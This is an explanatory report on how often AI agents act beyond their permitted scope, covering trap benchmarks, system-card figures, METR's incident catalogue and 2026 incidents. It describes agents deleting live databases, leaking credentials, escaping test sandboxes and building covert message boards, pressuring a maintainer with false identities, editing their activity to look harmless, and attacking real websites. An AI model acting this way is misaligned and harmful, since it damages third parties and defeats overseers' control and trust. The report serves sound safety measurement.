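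An agent can leave its scope more often than another and still do less serious damage. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope more than twice as often as GLM-4.6, but it set off 14 of the traps that the researchers rated critical, while GLM-4.6 set off 39. In a repeat of the benchmark, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 never set off the traps for destroying data. Its most common violations included exposing personal information, changing configuration files and weakening security checks.

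The traps also produce false alarms. Two people reviewed 50 runs, including 25 that the rules had flagged, and agreed with 19 of the 25 flags. The researchers trace the disagreements mainly to scenarios about timing errors, where a trap fired because the record of files was empty. In the repeat, Claude Code set off these traps in 73.3% of runs and OpenHands in none, so they exaggerate the difference between the two agents. But leaving out those scenarios lowers Claude Code's rate only from 12.4% to about 10.5%, still far above the 2.3% for OpenHands.

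### A search for failures

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to search for requests that cause trouble, whereas a fixed set of scenarios gives just as many runs to requests that every agent handles well. The program draws on 1,000 scenarios, sorted into 120 combinations of a kind of violation and a way of expressing permission. It makes 500 runs for each pairing of a product with a model. It spreads at least 360 of them evenly over the 24 kinds of violation and directs the rest to the combinations in which agents have failed most often so far. It also adds pressure, such as a note that a demonstration starts in five minutes or a bait file containing an access key.

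Across four products and five models, 19.51% of 10,000 runs counted as out of scope. Qu and colleagues call this an elicitation rate, meaning how often their method can produce the behaviour, and it can differ greatly from the rate in use. Suppose an agent oversteps in 5% of routine requests and 45% of awkward ones, and nine requests in ten are routine. The rate in use would be 9%, but a test with 180 routine requests and 320 awkward ones would give a rate of 31%.

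In the experiment, however, the search seems to have added little, because the traps fired slightly less often in the second half of the runs than in the first. The scoring probably matters more. Besides the traps, SNARE flags any run in which the agent adds or removes a file without being asked, even if the user would have welcomed the change. Under this rule, OpenHands went from the best product to the worst. With Sonnet 4.6, its rate rose from 1.1% in the first benchmark to 42.8%. Its average over the five models was 36.16%, compared with 11.20% to 16.08% for the other products.

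Some of the flagged actions may have been authorised. The program sometimes adds the phrase "Feel free to clean up anything else" to requests, which would ordinarily widen the scope, but the traps stay the same. The researchers also list 26 scenarios that caught at least 80% of the pairings tested on them, and in 11 of these the text gave explicit or implied permission.

In both benchmarks, the product explains more of the variation than the model does. In SNARE, the product accounts for 56% and the model for 21%, and the rest depends on the combination. But the safest product differs between the benchmarks, so OpenHands's low rates in the first are weaker evidence for having agents ask before continuing than they appear. The first benchmark counts violations listed in advance, while SNARE also counts untidiness. Users concerned about deleted passwords would give more weight to the first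 benchmark, while those who must account for every new file might prefer SNARE.

### What developers measure themselves

AI companies publish some of their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the failure rate on one test of destructive actions fell from 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Mythos Preview. In a second test, set in Claude Code, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18–25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40–48%. For the second test, the testers wrote the beginning of the model's output, a technique called prefill, which can lead a model to take actions it otherwise would not.

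Mythos Preview did better than its predecessors on both tests, but its rate on one test was more than 20 times its rate on the other. Neither rate can therefore be used as an estimate of how often the model destroys something in daily work. The improvement over older models is better evidence, because the models faced the same kind of situation within each test.

The same system card reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring, applied retrospectively to the model's outputs, found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. These rates are far lower than those in the benchmarks, partly because they are measured per completion (a single output), and a long coding job can need hundreds of completions. If each job took 200 completions and each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of getting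 around a restriction, about 2% of jobs would include a case. The figures also exclude anything the monitoring missed.

Anthropic had described similar behaviour in an earlier model without giving a rate. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the company found that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions in coding and computer use without asking permission. In rare cases it sent unauthorised emails to finish a task. During an internal pilot, it also aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which give access to a service much as passwords do.

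### What a catalogue can show

The largest collection of individual cases is *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models. METR had gathered 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. It scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope. This definition is narrower than the one in the benchmarks, which also covers an agent that deletes the wrong file by mistake.

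In 25 cases the agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That conclusion covers only cases that somebody caught, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe ones that companies missed or didn't report.

The 44 cases in METR's catalogue can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing the most interesting after finding more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21, nearly half the catalogue, came from Anthropic's system cards and concern its models, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more. Three came from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes that most of the 24 cases from public documents happened in real use, but the documents often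 give few details. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, did part of the scoring.

### Losses in ordinary use

Two database losses have become the standard examples of an agent leaving its scope in real use. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company whose software writes and runs programs for its users, deleted a live database. SNARE cites an incident record that lists 1,206 records about executives and more than 1,196 about companies among the losses. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system, so the agent's scope was about as explicit as it could be. This fits the full benchmark's finding that stating a boundary doesn't reliably keep an agent inside it.

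In 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running a Claude Opus model, erased the production database of a company called PocketOS during a migration. Jer Crane, who reported the loss, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds. Qu and colleagues add that no one was asked to confirm it, and that the backups were lost too because they were stored on the same volume as the database. Having backups therefore did not make the deletion reversible. An approval gate might have stopped the agent if the person approving had read the command. Backups stored elsewhere would have limited the damage either way.

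Many out-of-scope actions in ordinary work don't destroy anything. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a case that the security company NordLayer observed. An engineer asked a coding assistant to examine some proposed changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to an access token in a configuration file that also held passwords for live systems. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service.

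The trouble began because the company kept a token in a file with other passwords, although the project's instructions pointed only to the token. When the assistant later encountered a copy of the project without that file, it collected every environment variable on the computer, which exposed more passwords. It then recognised the leak and advised the engineer to replace the exposed passwords. A penalty on changed files would have been zero throughout.

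In NordLayer's other case, a company had blocked an assistant's access to its internal documentation. An employee asked whether there was another way in, and the assistant confirmed that there was. The assistant did what the employee wanted, but this went beyond what the employer allowed. Under the definition by Qu and colleagues, authorisation depends only on the request, so this would count as in scope. NordLayer sells protection against such leaks, so it has an interest in publicising them, and two cases don't show how many companies have the problem.

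### Security tests that reached real organisations

The most serious cases of 2026 came from tests of hacking ability, in which developers ask an agent to break into something and often switch off the usual safeguards to see what it can do. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their testing environment, which was their permitted scope, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

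According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, one shared interface in this case was an internal OpenAI service for distributing software packages, which the agents had turned into a message board. They exchanged passwords and assignments there for weeks. OpenAI rebuilt the service, revoked the passwords and deleted the board, but the agents set up another board by a different method and went on collaborating. The locality argument requires a complete map of the paths out of the workspace. The agents had found one path in a tool they needed for their work, and they later found a second.

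The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own records on July 23. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day, after finding that models might have reached the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company went through more than 141,000 transcripts and blamed the test environment's internet connection on a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The incidents involved three models, and the earliest dated from April, about three months before anyone noticed.

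These agents had permission to attack, but only inside a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude had been told it had no internet access. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and another uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. If the models believed what they had been told, they made an error of prediction, mistaking a live system for a copy, much as a coding agent may mistake a production database for a test one.

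By September, Anthropic had scanned 481 million transcripts and found four such incidents, all in tests that the same partner had built. These figures don't give a useful incident rate, because an agent in a properly sealed test cannot reach anyone. The company has since deployed a classifier that runs during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

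### Nineteen actions in ten runs

On July 28 the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and stopped the test responsible within about an hour. Unlike most accounts of incidents, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the number of runs as well as failures. Across 122 runs, seven models had tried to break into simulated networks. In ten of those runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all.

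| Model | Runs | Runs with an out-of-scope action | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project on GitHub, then created several false identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

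The 21% rate applies only to these conditions. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended scope, although agents also overstepped in runs where the task was solvable. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so part of the count comes from one connected series of actions.

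Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had assumed that models with safety training didn't need such an instruction. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that the prompts set no specific restrictions on internet use, and that the conditions don't represent any of its released models. This is a fair objection to applying the rate to ordinary use, but a less convincing defence of the agent's judgement, because a person hired to attack a practice network would know without being told that deceiving a stranger was not part of the job. The small pilot by Qu and colleagues had shown the same weakness, with agents overstepping more often when nobody had written the boundary down.

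AISI doesn't know when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and describes the evidence as mixed. It has since tightened network access and begun building monitoring that can block an action during a run. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved as intended.

Outside researchers disagree about how much the episode shows. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that the system had done what its testers asked: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that describing an AI as going rogue obscures the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, stressed that agents from several developers had chosen unauthorised routes when these looked useful, even though the companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing this.

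Their points are compatible. The testers' instructions explain why an agent attacked anything, but not why it turned to a real maintainer when it had a simulated network to attack. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating the cases as one kind of failure. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. But he said that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of these cases.

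### Forms, fees and a false police tip

Later in the year, developers reported lesser violations in tests unrelated to hacking. OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had meddled with sites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. On October 9, Anthropic published a report on its models' conduct on live websites, some of which belonged to federal, state or local agencies.

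In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in the tip form and wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, though the page gave none. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content and did not mean to deceive anyone.

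The Philadelphia police department's filter marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up and the practical effect was close to zero. Nothing on Anthropic's side limited the effect. Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, more than two months after the model sent it, and the department called the delay unacceptable.

Other cases show different ways of misjudging a boundary:

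- An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.
- Haiku 4.5, told to stop before the final submission, submitted forms several times because it expected a further page asking for confirmation.
- Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool and exploited a flaw in the server to finish its calculations.
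- Mythos 5 obtained data from a state agency without paying the fee that the agency charges, while working for one of Anthropic's researchers and not in a test.

In the first two failures, the model seems to have misjudged what would happen next. In the last two, it worked around an obstacle, which Anthropic calls persistence. More accurate predictions would prevent the first kind of failure but might make an agent better at working around obstacles.

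Anthropic considers all these cases much less serious than the hacking incidents and says they had minimal real-world impact. It has moved some tests offline, dropped others, restricted its web tools and extended an earlier internet cut-off to all its internal evaluations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Trump administration responded by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models.

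### A task with no solution

The idea that impossible tasks push agents out of their scope led to another incident in October 2026. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian account of a report by the news site BleepingComputer, describes an experiment by Trajectory Labs, which had earlier tested auto mode. The company asked agents for the official answers to nonexistent mathematics problems that were supposedly part of a benchmark owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. It repeatedly told them never to stop or give up.

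On October 20 about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' passwords and internal records. Epoch AI noticed and set up a decoy and a channel for the agents to message its staff. In three hours it logged 36,411 requests to the decoy, 487 messages and more than 200 attempts to reach its evaluation records. Some agents posed as employees. Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real site.

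Nobody had told the agents to break in, but the instructions left them no permitted way to finish the task. Reporting that it was impossible would have disobeyed the order never to give up. The case is therefore useful evidence of what extreme instructions can produce, but much less useful for judging ordinary requests, where a user would usually accept being told that the task is impossible. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this independently.
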